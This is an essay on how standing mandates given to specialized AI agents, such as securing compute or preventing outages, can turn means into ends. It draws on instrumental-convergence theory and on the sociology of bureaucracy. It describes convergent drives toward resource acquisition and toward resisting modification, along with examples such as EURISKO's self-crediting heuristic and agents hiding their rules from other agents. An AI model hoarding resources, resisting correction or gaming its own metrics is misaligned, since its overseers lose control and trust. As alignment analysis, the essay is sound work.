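# Instrumental Subgoals as the Standing Mandates of Specialized AI Units

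## What it means to make a means into a unit's whole job

Developers now build software systems in which several AI agents with different roles work on the same task. One agent plans, and others write code, search the web or check results. Such a system needs compute (processors, and the electricity and data-center space to run them). It also has to be protected against intruders and stay online. The obvious way to meet these needs is to make each one the permanent job of one agent, as companies do with departments. Compute, security and uptime are useful to the organization only as means to its other goals, but for the agent assigned to supply one of them, supplying it is the whole goal.

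Suppose AI agents run an entire software firm. Its top-level objective, the goal of the organization as a whole, is to make products that customers find useful enough to pay for. An orchestrator divides the work, assigns the parts and combines the results. Product agents write and maintain the software. A purchasing agent is instructed to secure compute, a security agent to protect the systems from attack, and a reliability agent to prevent outages. Each agent or group of agents with one such function is a unit.

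The firm is invented, but much of its structure already exists. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the term "AI organization" for a system of language-model agents that take on different roles, communicate and work toward a common goal. They built a small software team of this kind. A project manager agent receives a document with the business goal and acceptance criteria, splits the job into sub-tasks that can run in parallel, and assigns them as tickets. Coding agents with access to a shared codebase write the parts and ask each other for approval. The team works on one project of four to six core files, and none of its agents has a permanent post, so a standing purchasing agent is an extrapolation from it, though a short one.

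### Means and ends

An instrumental goal is one that an agent holds only for what it contributes to some further goal. A terminal goal is one that an agent holds for its own sake, with no further goal to limit it. The words sound alike in ordinary speech (people "want" both the medicine and the recovery), and Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, uses a small formal model to pull them apart. An ideal decision-maker has a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function *U* that gives each outcome a number, and a probability for each outcome given each action. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

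EU(*A*) = Σ *U*(*O*) · P(*O* | *A*), summed over all outcomes *O*.

In his example, a sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death utility 0. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The utility function assigns no value to penicillin itself. All of the drug's value comes from the probabilities, which represent the decision-maker's beliefs about what leads to what. If the decision-maker comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the drug loses its value, even though what the decision-maker ultimately cares about hasn't changed.

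Compute plays the same role in the software firm. The firm's objective concerns products and customers, and processors matter to it only because of the belief that more of them mean better service. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, reasons for an end "transmit" to the means. When the end no longer needs the means, it gives no reason to pursue them.

Some means are useful for so many ends that one can predict an agent will seek them without knowing what the agent is for. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence. An early statement of it comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, who lists tendencies that he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI system "unless explicitly counteracted". Such a system will try to improve itself, to guard its utility function against modification, to protect itself from harm, and to acquire resources and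 use them efficiently. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the thesis its name and a list of five convergent means:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can still work on its goal;
- goal-content integrity, because an agent that still has the goal later will still pursue it;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning makes for better decisions;
- technological perfection, because better technology gets more output from the same input;
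- resource acquisition, because nearly every project uses up matter, energy or computation.

Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a human-like inner urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, he points out, but filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies because it avoids trouble that would interfere with many other goals. His account better fits an organization of agents, where resources can accumulate without anything feeling an urge to acquire them.

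The software firm's support units match these lists closely. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess against good players. It needs computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, so it forms subgoals of getting more of both. It also has reason to guard against intrusion and to prevent anyone from unplugging it. Purchasing, security and reliability therefore follow from a goal that has nothing to do with software products. A designer could set up the three units before anyone had decided what the firm would sell, and their instructions could stay unchanged if the firm moved from accounting tools to video games.

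How far the thesis holds is debatable. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests it with decision theory, assuming that an agent's basic desires are drawn at random. He finds that rationality then biases the agent toward certain choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its present desires. Only the second kind is on Bostrom's list. Bostrom himself allows that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources if it has no easy way to acquire them or competes with others of similar strength. These doubts concern what an agent would work out for itself. They don't apply to the software firm's design, because the purchasing agent there doesn't have to discover that compute is useful when someone has already made acquiring it the agent's job.

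### Three ways of holding a subgoal

A subgoal is a state of affairs that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. For example, the purchasing agent may have the subgoal of having enough compute. It can hold this subgoal in three ways, which look the same as long as business is good. It can derive the subgoal from the top-level objective each time it acts, receive it as a task that ends, or hold it as a standing mandate. A standing mandate is a permanent job that comes with no duty to check whether it still serves the top-level objective.

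They diverge when demand falls. Suppose the firm rents 1,000 processors for $1 a month each, and each processor brings in $3 a month when it serves a customer and nothing when it is idle. With enough customers to keep all 1,000 busy, the firm makes a profit of $2,000 a month. If demand halves and the firm changes nothing, the 500 busy processors bring in $1,500, the rent is still $1,000, and the profit falls to $500.

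A purchasing agent that derives its subgoal from the objective now recalculates. An extra processor would cost 1 and earn nothing, and each idle one it gives up saves 1. It therefore stops buying and lets 500 leases go, and the profit recovers to 1,000. In Yudkowsky's example, a man on his way out to buy chocolate, car keys in his pocket, hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. He takes the keys out of his pocket. He needs no separate rule to do this, because he wanted the keys only to drive and wanted to drive only to get the chocolate. Bostrom notes that an agent has reason to protect its final goals from change but will routinely want to change its subgoals as it learns more. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, adds the condition that instrumental goals last only as long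 as they are useful "in a well-functioning mind". That condition may not hold for an organization of several agents, which is not obviously one mind.

Suppose the orchestrator instead gives the agent the task of securing another 100 processors by the end of the month. If the agent does not know that demand has fallen, or does not consider that its concern, it completes the order. The firm then has 1,100 processors and a profit of 400. The mistake is limited because the task is over and the agent has nothing more to buy. The orchestrator must then decide what to ask for next, which is a natural time to check the sales figures.

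A purchasing agent with a standing mandate to secure compute has no reason to stop buying when the number of customers falls, because the mandate doesn't mention customers. If the agent adds 100 processors a month, the profit drops by 100 a month. After five months the firm has 1,500 processors, two thirds of them idle, and earns nothing, even though the agent has done its job every month.

The numbers are made up, and most firms would have a budget that stopped the purchases sooner, but the example shows that someone has to compare processors with other uses of the money. Omohundro describes a "resource balance principle" for a rational system with several subsystems: it should move resources among them until a little more would contribute equally to expected utility in each. After the fall in demand, money would do more good in, say, product development than in processors. A unit whose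 mandate covers only processors has no reason to make that comparison. The orchestrator could make it, if it knows the figures and someone has given it the job of reviewing mandates it handed out long ago.

A mandate can be worded to include some of its purpose. Under the mandate "Keep capacity a tenth above forecast demand", the purchasing agent would have reduced capacity. But such wording only helps with changes its author foresaw. If customers start running the software on their own machines, demand for the product may rise while the firm's need for processors falls, and the agent would buy more processors under the improved mandate.

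### Three ways of installing a mandate

"The purchasing agent's job is to secure compute" can describe quite different facts about the agent. The simplest is that the underlying model receives a written instruction before it starts work. Shen and colleagues define an agent this way, as a single language model with a role given by a prompt. Such a role is easy to install and remove, since a different prompt would make the same model a security agent.

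A developer can also install a mandate through the reward used in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If the developer runs the purchasing agent through thousands of simulated quarters and scores it only on the compute it secures, the model's weights may come to encode a tendency to acquire compute, which new instructions might not override. It is then hard to tell whether the model has learned to pursue compute for its own sake, to pursue whatever seems to earn a high score, or to pursue compute only in situations that resemble the simulations.

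An agent's metrics, tools and permissions can also give it a mandate. For example, a purchasing agent might have a dashboard that shows the number of processors under contract but no sales data, and a tool for signing leases but none for ending them. Whatever its actual goals, this agent will act as though its only goal were to acquire compute, because it cannot see a reason to stop and could not give a processor back if it did.

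Giving an agent only part of a job can measurably affect what it takes into account. Shen and colleagues gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, the same jobs both as a single agent and as an organization of agents. One job was to build a news recommender that maximized views from a collection containing fake stories. The single agents mostly combined a language-model predictor with hard-coded safeguards (30 of 50 runs), while the software teams mostly built a predictor with no explicit guardrails (37 of 50). The researchers conclude from the transcripts that splitting the work left each agent with a narrow sub-problem, and that constraints nobody had written into the sub-task tended to drop out. In a second setting, a simulated consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow ones, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering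 them.

The agents' narrow roles do not show that they had acquired narrow terminal goals. A written role is only one input to a model that also knows what purchasing departments are for and has been trained to be helpful and to follow a published code of conduct. Such a model may well read "secure compute" as a sensible new employee would, as shorthand for "secure the compute we need". Shen and colleagues also have evidence that the role text alone does not determine what an agent pursues. When they put a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, into the same consultancy, the gap in ethics scores between organization and single agent shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it did not shrink in the news task. Ethics scores are an indirect measure of an agent's ends, but if the role alone fixed those ends, changing the model should not have made so much difference in the consultancy.

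One can find out whether an agent values a goal as a means or as an end by asking what it would do if the goal stopped being useful. Yudkowsky recommends such questions ("Would you do X if Y") to people tracing the origins of their own values, but warns that the answers can mislead. The purchasing agent can be tested by telling it that demand has halved and giving it the power to cancel leases. If it cancels them, or at least asks the orchestrator, it was treating compute as a means. If it understands the news and keeps buying, it treats compute as an end, at least in that role. An agent that never hears about the drop in demand will keep buying in either case, so one can't tell from its purchases which way it values compute. Even an informed agent's response may not settle the question, because the same thing can have value both as a means and as an end, as the University of Hong Kong's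 *Intrinsic values* observes.

### A job without its reason

Seen from outside, the firm does what Omohundro and Bostrom expect of a capable agent with almost any goal: it gathers resources, guards its systems and keeps itself running. In their account, a single agent does these things because it has worked out that they serve its goal. In the firm, the reason for acquiring resources and the act of acquiring them belong to different agents. The orchestrator set up the purchasing unit for the sake of the products, but it leaves all the buying to the purchasing agent, which under its mandate does not buy for the sake of the products. The puzzle is that no agent acquires resources for the sake of the top-level objective, even though acquiring them is one agent's entire job.

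There are three views of what happens when a means becomes a unit's whole job. The first is that the means loses its limits, because the original goal determined when the agent should stop and what it should leave intact. The second, from the sociology of bureaucracy, is that offices turn means into ends even when nobody intends it, a process Robert Merton called goal displacement. The third is that narrow, fixed mandates make organizations safer and more effective, because an agent with a small, stable job is easier to direct and check. Supporters of these views disagree about how much the organization loses when each unit serves only its own subgoal, and about whether AI agents come to treat an assigned role as an end. They also disagree about whether a set of harmless-looking mandates can add up to power-seeking by the organization, and whether limits and supervision can keep a mandate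 tied to its purpose.

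## The view that a means made into an end loses its limits

Suppose a man wants to bake one chocolate cake and cares about nothing else, now or ever. Once the cake is done, he loses nothing if the oven melts or the spare eggs break. But suppose he finds before baking that he has no cocoa powder and must go out for some. If he wrecks the oven or breaks the eggs in his hurry to leave, the trip is pointless, because he still needs both. His goal of baking the cake limits how he can run the errand, even though nobody gave him a list of things to leave intact.

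Some alignment researchers use this example to argue that instrumental and terminal goals differ in kind, because only instrumental goals carry unstated constraints. The cook has more constraints when he works in a restaurant, where the terminal goal is the restaurant's long-term success and the cake is one customer's order. He doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will want, so he avoids using up ingredients or ruining tools that another dish might need. He also shares the kitchen, so if he takes eggs from the carton, he puts the rest back where his colleagues expect them or tells them where the eggs are. He therefore has reason not to obstruct other subgoals (including ones that nobody has yet), to stay predictable, and to leave shared resources usable.

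The argument also changes what follows from instrumental convergence. Nearly every job in the kitchen needs clean plates, counter space and money. A cook whose final goal is this one cake has a reason to hoard all three, and might grab them in advance and let the other cooks manage without. A cook who bakes the cake for the restaurant's sake knows just as well that everyone needs these things, but he has no reason to hoard them. He concludes that he should keep them available, perhaps by wiping down a counter he isn't using.

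### What the three mandates leave out

If the argument is right, an orchestrator that turns a subgoal into a standing mandate passes on the task without the constraints that the larger goal placed on it. In the software firm, a purchasing agent that wanted compute for the sake of the products would leave money for the people and agents who make them. If its whole job is to secure compute, a three-year lease that uses up next year's development budget counts as a success.

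The security agent's mandate leaves out customers, so an agent that cares only about intrusions has no reason to count the ones it turns away, and a system that nobody can log in to is very hard to break into. It may also keep its access rules secret from the coding agents, since an attacker might read whatever they can read. The coding agents then can't predict which of their changes it will block. The reliability agent will notice that many outages follow software updates. A firm might have the fewest outages if it never updated anything, but a firm that sells software needs to update it. The mandates can also conflict. The reliability agent wants idle processors in reserve, but the security agent may veto the new supplier that the purchasing agent has found for them.

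These are extreme readings, and a capable model might supply the missing purpose itself. Experiments on goal drift could test whether it does. The argument is about the reasons the mandate itself gives the agent, and a mandate to prevent intrusions gives it no reason to let customers in.

*Terminal vs instrumental* says that one can usually judge terminal value from a single event, whereas instrumental value is "nonlocal" because it depends on what the event leads to. This difference may tempt a designer to give a unit a means as its end, since a mandate that covers only the means is much easier to assign and check. For example, a purchasing agent's dashboard shows how many processors are under contract today, but their value to the firm depends on what product agents and customers do with them over the following months. A mandate based only on the number of processors omits that later use,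 and with it the agent's reasons to stop buying.

### When a subgoal overrides the goal it served

Yudkowsky (2001) raises an early version of this worry in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for an AI with benevolent goals. He calls it a "subgoal stomp" when a subgoal overrides the goal it served. This should not happen in his design, because a subgoal, like the penicillin in his later essay, has no value of its own. In one of his examples, an action is worth 14.81 more than its alternative, so an event with an 83 percent chance of leading to that action is worth 12.29. If the value of the action drops to 10.06, the value of the event automatically drops to 8.35.

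Yudkowsky calls subgoals "cached" results. They save an agent the work of judging every action directly by how well it serves the final goal, and an agent with enough computing power could do without them. On this account, a standing mandate is a subgoal that nobody rechecks against the final goal.

His main example is an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the proof and kills everyone, probably including the person who asked for it. He sees two ways this could happen. In the first, the AI might hold the proof as a subgoal but fail to look far enough ahead to notice the harm. He thinks designers can manage this error. Even with a crude check on how many grams of matter a plan affects, the AI would know when to think longer, and a more intelligent AI would make fewer such mistakes.

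The other way is for the designer to make the proof the AI's terminal goal. "This lossy transmission omits the parent-goal context," Yudkowsky writes. That context included the facts that somebody has to be there to receive the proof and that nobody wants it enough to kill for it. More intelligence does not help, because the AI is not mistaken about its own goal. He says people propose such designs because they see sensitivity to context as a loophole and hope that an unconditional goal will give them more control. An orchestrator's designer might reason the same way about "never run short of compute".

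The wiki entry *Subgoal stomp* also distinguishes a fault in the agent from a fault in what the designer asked for. In the first case, a man sets out to get rich in order to live well, but after years of work he cares only about money, so his own goals have changed. In the second, a software manager pays a bonus for every bug found and fixed, and her staff may produce as many easy bugs as they can to collect it, which does not improve the software. Standing mandates resemble the manager's bonus, because the firm can lose even when every unit does its job perfectly.

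Yudkowsky also discusses a real program, though it is weak evidence for this view. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO invented rules of thumb and scored each for its worth. Lenat reported in 1983 that one rule, h59, had climbed almost to the maximum score of 999. He and his colleagues found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, h59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. They eventually moved a small part of the code to where the program could not alter it. Yudkowsky classes the episode as "wireheading", in which a system pursues the indicator of success instead of success itself. The evidence is weak because h59 raised its score through discoveries it had not contributed to, rather than by pursuing a useful means too far. The closest parallel in the software firm would be a purchasing agent that edits its own count of processors.

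In the same passage he rejects the idea that a subgoal could work against the goal it serves. "Subgoals do not have independent decisive power," he writes, because a higher-level process makes all the decisions and judges them only by the final goal. An action that favored a subgoal at the unavoidable expense of its parent goal would not even tempt such a mind. This seems right for the single mind he had in view, but in an AI organization the purchasing agent has its own model, tools and budget, and it chooses its own actions. By dividing the work, the orchestrator has given the subgoal its own decision-maker, which it would lack inside one mind. The agent also did not devise the plan it is part of, and in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* Yudkowsky remarks that he rarely sees people lose track of plans they devised themselves.

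### The errand that should stop when tea will do

The online writer plex makes a related point with a smaller errand in *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*. A process that wants caffeine decides on coffee and starts a subprocess to fetch some. The coffee machine is broken, so the parent process decides to have tea instead, and the subprocess should stop. But an agent, as plex uses the word, predicts what its actions will lead to and picks those that bring about the state it aims for. An agent that aims at coffee would respond to the broken machine by walking to the coffee shop, and it would treat the parent's switch to tea as another obstacle.

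Plex concludes that a parent process has to manage the agents it starts, and that how closely it does so accounts for much of what people mean by "instrumental" and "terminal". A closely managed agent works in a sandbox, reports on its actions, and has a kill switch and blind spots that its manager chose. An unmanaged agent pursues its aims without oversight. Plex sees a spectrum between the two, with cases loosely clustered toward either end. Instead of controlling an agent closely, the parent can pick one that already values honesty and transparency and accepts correction, and then leave it fairly free.

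For the software firm, this shifts the question from the purchasing agent's inner goals to its position. An agent that wanted compute for its own sake might do little harm if the orchestrator could cancel its orders at any time. But the orchestrator has to know when to cancel, and under a standing mandate nobody is responsible for deciding that. The firm may control the agent's individual actions closely, logging every purchase and approving every supplier, and still never ask whether it needs the processors.

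*Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* also warns that management can weaken an agent in many ways. To keep the agent away from a few bad actions, plex writes, a manager tends to close off a much larger range of useful thought. This claim is based on plex's own observation, with no experiment to support it.

Several readers doubted that the picture fits the human mind. One with a background in computational neuroscience argued that a brain can do only one piece of strategic planning at a time and switches between goals. On this account, goals compete for attention but don't produce rival plans, because planning takes the whole system. Others disagreed and described drives that seemed to work against each other, such as the wish to put off tomorrow by staying awake. If the doubters are right, the coffee example describes people badly but may describe AI organizations rather well, because separate agents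 can plan at the same time, each with its own instructions.

### What the missing context costs

A small model with invented numbers shows how much a mandate can lose. Suppose that *c* processors are worth 40√*c* dollars a month to the firm, so that each additional one helps a little less than the one before, and that each costs $2 a month. The firm's net gain is then

*N*(*c*) = 40√*c* − 2*c*.

The gain is greatest when one more processor would bring in exactly what it costs. This happens when 20/√*c* = 2, or *c* = 100. The firm then gets $400 worth of computing for $200 and gains $200.

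If the purchasing agent has a mandate to secure as much compute as possible and a budget of $600, it buys 300 processors. They are worth about $693 to the firm, so the firm gains about $93. The last processor brings in roughly $1.15 and costs $2. The accounts don't look alarming, because the firm still makes money on its computing, but it has given up more than half of the gain it could have had. Only the budget stopped the agent. With $800, it would have bought 400 processors and reduced the gain to zero.

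If demand falls and the processors are worth only 20√*c*, the firm needs 25, for a gain of $50. The agent still buys 300, and the firm loses about $254 a month. If the mandate were instead to hold exactly 100 processors, the firm would gain the full $200 before the fall in demand and nothing after it, when the processors would be worth $200 and cost $200.

The mandates look different again if demand grows and the processors are worth 60√*c*:

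| Worth of *c* processors | Best number | Gain at best number | Gain from "hold 100" | Gain from "buy all you can" with $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20√*c* (demand has fallen) | 25 | $50 | $0 | −$254 |
| 40√*c* (original demand) | 100 | $200 | $200 | $93 |
| 60√*c* (demand has grown) | 225 | $450 | $400 | $439 |

A fixed target limits the excess. With 100 processors the firm at least breaks even in all three cases, while the open-ended mandate costs it $254 in the bad one. But the target still becomes outdated. It was right at first because somebody had compared what processors were worth with their price, and the mandate kept the resulting number but not the comparison. In the growing market the open-ended mandate beats the fixed one by $39, so a firm that expanded for several years might reasonably think the open-ended mandate was better until its first bad quarter.

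The agent could reach the best number in every row by buying until one more processor would bring in less than $2. To do so, it needs a current estimate of what processors are worth, which depends on sales and the product agents' plans. A lower spending cap or an expiry date could reduce the loss, but neither would supply that estimate.

### How far the argument holds

This need for information is also a difficulty for the restaurant example. Its proponents hold that restraint is a natural part of having an instrumental goal and needs no special ingredient. But a cook who cares about the restaurant can still use the last of the cream that a colleague needed, if he doesn't know about the colleague's order. Yudkowsky's AI that doesn't look far enough ahead is a similar case. Holding a goal as a means gives an agent a reason to respect the other subgoals, but it still has to find out what they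 are. If the cook is unsure, he has a reason to ask before he takes the cream, which an agent with a mandate to make cake lacks. The proponents themselves treat the constraints as not yet spelled out. They propose that researchers take a class of optimization problems, split them into subproblems, and write down what each subproblem implicitly has to leave alone.

Sometimes an agent does better by ignoring context. Yudkowsky gives the example of a traveler who always leaves for the airport 30 minutes early, even on days when it looks like a waste of time. The traveler can't foresee everything that might cause a delay, and waiting half an hour is much better than missing a flight. Similarly, if the reliability agent recalculated the value of the backup servers every week, it might decide to drop them after a quiet year. A standing rule protects the firm against this. This is a good argument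 for some fixed mandates, but not for open-ended ones, since the traveler leaves 30 minutes early rather than as early as possible, and doesn't go if the airline has cancelled the flight.

A more serious limit is that the constraints protect only those who share the objective. The cook spares his colleagues because their work also serves the restaurant, but he has no such reason to spare a taxi driver in another city. A purchasing agent that fully served the software firm's objective might still outbid a hospital for electricity if that objective gave the hospital no weight. Restoring the context to the agent's job would make it work better with the rest of the firm, but would not make it treat outsiders any better.

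Proponents answer that outsiders, whatever they want, mostly need the same few things, such as money and space, so an agent that tried not to get in the way of these common needs anywhere would stay out of nearly everyone's way. Their most ambitious idea is to build an AI with only instrumental goals and no terminal goal, in the hope that it would be "corrigible", meaning roughly that it would stay open to correction and keep its actions visible to others. For now this is a research proposal. The restaurant example was convincing because the cook and the others worked for the same restaurant, which gave the cook a reason to leave plates for them. The proposal removes that reason. An agent that shares no objective with the taxi driver needs some other reason to leave him anything, and a designer would have to supply it.

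One can also doubt that instrumental and terminal goals are different things. *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* replies to Richard Ngo, who finds the distinction confused. The case for his doubt rests on a comparison with evolution. A plant's genes for chlorophyll are very hard to replace because they evolved early and later genes had to be compatible with them. Nothing else sets them apart, but a biologist could call them "terminal" because the plant's other genes seem to exist in order to pass them on, and the label would even give correct predictions. Goals may develop in the same way. A person starts with a few values and finds strategies for them, and those strategies harden and give rise to further strategies. It would then be more useful to ask which goals have power over which others, and which are easiest to replace.

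On this account, the purchasing agent's mandate falls somewhere between a means and an end, and it becomes more like an end as the firm signs longer leases and other agents come to rely on the spare capacity. Defenders of the distinction reply that the two still differ, because an agent drops a means when it learns that the means no longer helps. They add that a means doesn't always become an end, since plenty of people do a job for years without growing to love it. The dispute matters less to the firm than it seems to, because the firm pays $600 a month for $346 worth of computing whether the agent's goal is terminal or merely hard to replace.

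Another analogy, closer to the firm than the comparison with genes, is that goals may create subgoals as founders hire staff, who then hire staff of their own. Subgoals that stop helping are usually dropped, but some become hard to drop, just as staff may in time push their leaders around. Ngo's side can reply that nobody hires employees without giving them some influence over the company. His critics ask whether the founders wouldn't prevent this drift if they could do so without giving anything up.

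## The view that offices turn means into ends by themselves

Sociologists have long studied how hired staff affect the goals of the people who hired them. In Max Weber's classic account of bureaucracy, an organization divides its work into offices with set duties, fills them with trained experts and governs them by general rules. The American sociologist Robert Merton agreed that this arrangement brings precision and reliability, but he thought Weber had said almost nothing about its drawbacks. In a 1940 essay, "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", he argued that officials come to treat their means as ends. He called this the displacement of goals and argued that it happens to able and conscientious people without anyone intending it.

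Merton's *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957) reprints the essay with small changes. One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau held that he had not met this condition because he had been in Antarctica with Byrd. He had sailed under the American flag, on an American expedition, to a base called Little America, but the bureau explained that it could not treat the base as American soil without trespassing on an international question. Presumably the residence rule existed to make sure that new citizens had really settled in the country, but the officials applied it without asking whether it was meant to cover an absence like his.

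### From discipline to rigidity

An organization with many offices works well only if each can predict what the others will do, so it uses discipline to make its officials behave more reliably than people usually do. Merton argues that discipline holds only when strong feelings support it, so the organization instills in its officials a devotion to duty, a keen sense of the limits of their authority, and methodical habits. It also makes these feelings stronger than the work requires, which Merton compares to an engineer designing a bridge to carry more than the expected load.

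Merton traces the trouble to this margin of safety. The officials' feelings shift from the organization's aims to the details of the rules, and following the rules, which began as a means, becomes a value in itself. When a case comes up that the rule-makers did not foresee, the officials apply the rules anyway, and the devotion that generally makes the office efficient makes it inefficient. He adds that the officials seldom fully see the problem, because the rules have become symbols to them as well as tools.

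Merton connects this with what the economist Thorstein Veblen called "trained incapacity", in which a person's abilities act as blind spots. He borrows an example from Kenneth Burke. Chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings also come when the same bell calls them to be slaughtered, because they can't tell that the situation has changed. A purchasing agent trained on years of rising demand might make a similar mistake in the month when demand fell, by buying early as it had learned to do.

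Officials feel so strongly about rules partly because the organization offers them a secure job, a pension, pay that rises in steps and promotion by seniority. These rewards encourage officials to follow the rules, but they also make them timid and conservative. Colleagues who are promoted by seniority hardly compete with each other, so they come to feel that they share a common fate, and they may defend their own interests instead of serving the public or their elected superiors. If a newly elected superior fails to respect their status, Merton writes, citing President Lowell of Harvard, officials may withhold detailed information so that he makes mistakes, or bring him more documents than he can sign, let alone read. Merton doesn't think self-interest explains all of this. He says officials also take pride in their craft, as even pickpockets do when they master a difficult theft, and dislike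 changes that others impose on it.

Merton acknowledged earlier versions of this idea in a footnote, including the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt's "heterogony of ends" and the political scientist Harold Lasswell's remark about the human animal's "infinite capacity for making ends of his means". He considered the fullest psychological account to be Gordon Allport's theory of the "functional autonomy of motives", which explains how means become ends within one person. Allport describes a former sailor who may have come to love the sea only because he earned his living there, but who still longs for it now that he is a wealthy banker. Merton asked which features of an organization cause the same change in its staff.

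The essay offers examples rather than measurements, and a later survey found evidence against part of it. In "Bureaucratic Man" (1971), Melvin Kohn compared about 3,100 working American men and found that those in more bureaucratic organizations were slightly more flexible in their thinking and more open to change. He credited this partly to job security, which Merton had listed among the causes of timidity. Kohn's result makes it hard to believe that bureaucracies generally make offices rigid by making people rigid, although people who think flexibly in an interview may still apply the rules rigidly at work.

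### How delegation divides interests

Philip Selznick described another route to the same result, which depends less on feelings about rules and more on the division of work. "An Approach to a Theory of Bureaucracy" (1943) starts from the fact that people have to act through agents to achieve more than they can alone. The person who begins the work is concerned with its goal, but the agent is also concerned with his own position, such as keeping his post and staying on good terms with the people he deals with. The daily problems of the office take up more and more of the staff's time and thought, until in practice they replace the goal the organization still claims to pursue.

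Selznick's main case is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, produce electricity and develop a poor farming region. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he describes how the agency gained expertise and local support by delegating its farm program to the agricultural colleges of the valley states. But the colleges had close ties to the better-off farmers, and the TVA's agricultural staff came to defend the colleges' interests inside the agency. The staff opposed the TVA's policy of keeping a wide strip of land around the reservoirs publicly owned, and got it changed. This is one researcher's reading of one agency, but it shows a unit changing the whole agency's policy while doing what its members regarded as their job.

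James March and Herbert Simon condensed the argument in *Organizations* (1958). Delegation is meant to give units specialized skills, but it also gives them separate interests. The units come into conflict, and their members adopt the unit's goal as their own. March and Simon expected this to happen more when people can't easily check whether an action serves the whole organization's goal. The software firm has this difficulty with compute, because it is easier to measure the amount of compute than to judge its value. The purchasing agent's record of past work would also consist almost entirely of leases, prices and suppliers, so if the agent based its next decision on that record, it would find little there about customers.

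In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen argued that bureaus seek the largest budget they can get, because an official's salary, reputation and power tend to grow with it. The bureau is the only supplier of its service, and the legislature doesn't know what the service costs to produce, as the bureau does. The bureau can therefore make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The legislature will accept as long as the service is worth at least its total price.

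In the compute example, the software firm does best with 100 processors. A purchasing unit in the position of Niskanen's bureau would ask for 400, the number at which their total value equals their total cost. If the firm's only alternative is to have no processors, it neither gains nor loses by accepting. In Niskanen's simplest case, where the value of an extra unit falls in a straight line and its cost stays constant, the bureau supplies twice the best amount. Here it supplies four times the best amount, because the value of extra processors falls more slowly once the firm has a lot of them.

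The main evidence against Niskanen concerns officials' motive for seeking larger budgets. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap (1989) studied pay in US federal agencies and found that an agency's growth had little effect on its staff's salaries. Patrick Dunleavy (1991) argued that senior officials often prefer a small bureau with interesting policy work to a large one whose budget mostly passes through to others. In the same year Niskanen revised his theory, proposing that officials try to maximize the part of the budget they can spend as they like, rather than the total.

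These objections don't help the software firm much. Its purchasing agent draws no salary, but it doesn't need a private reason to want more compute if its job is to acquire compute. The other half of Niskanen's theory applies more easily. An orchestrator that depends on the purchasing agent to tell it what compute costs and how much the firm needs may approve an order that leaves the firm no better off.

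### What people in different departments notice

In 1958, DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon tested whether people adopt the outlook of their unit by giving managers from different departments the same problem. They asked 23 middle managers to read a long case about a steel company and name the problem that a new president should deal with first. Six of the managers worked in sales, five in production, four in accounting and eight in other functions, according to *I’ll See It When I Believe It*, a chapter of the business book *Decide and Conquer*. Five of the six sales managers (83 percent) put sales first, compared with five of the other 17 managers (29 percent).

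If the ten managers who named sales had been picked at random from the 23, they would have included five or more of the six sales managers only about 3 percent of the time. But the result is fragile, because if one of those five had named a different problem, the figure would have been 13 percent.

Textbooks have also oversimplified the finding. Three of the four accountants in the study named sales, but OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, tells students that everyone saw his own specialty as more important than the others. Dearborn and Simon explained that these accountants analyzed the profitability of products, so they often dealt with the sales department. This may be right, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the answers.

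Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. In *Selectivity and selective perception* (1988), James Walsh recorded managers' entire work histories and the structure of their beliefs, and measured in three ways how they handled information in a loosely defined decision problem. He concluded that they did not process information as simple-mindedly as people had inferred from Dearborn and Simon's study. In *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception* (1995), Waller, Huber and Glick conducted a field study of top executives and found that experience in a particular function had no effect on which changes the executives perceived in their organizations' environments.

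In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) replicated Dearborn and Simon's study and Walsh's, and concluded that the two had disagreed because they used different procedures. Managers took a broader view when the researchers encouraged them to identify more problems. Those with experience in an area also tended to perceive less rather than more, which Beyer and colleagues call "selective imperception". So a manager who names sales first may be well aware of other problems and mention them if asked for a list. If AI agents are similar, an orchestrator would learn more by asking the purchasing agent for every problem it has noticed than for the most urgent one.

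Even a clear difference in views between departments would not show that the departments caused it, because people who already think that sales matter most may choose to work in sales. Developers can avoid this problem with AI agents by putting copies of the same model into different roles.

People may also notice a problem and not report it. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) write that organizations discourage subordinates from reporting observations outside their assigned responsibilities. On the morning of the Challenger disaster, a crew inspected the ice on the space shuttle and its launch pad. They noticed very low temperatures on the solid rocket boosters but did not report them because their assignment was the ice. Investigators later traced the explosion to a booster seal that had lost its flexibility in the cold.

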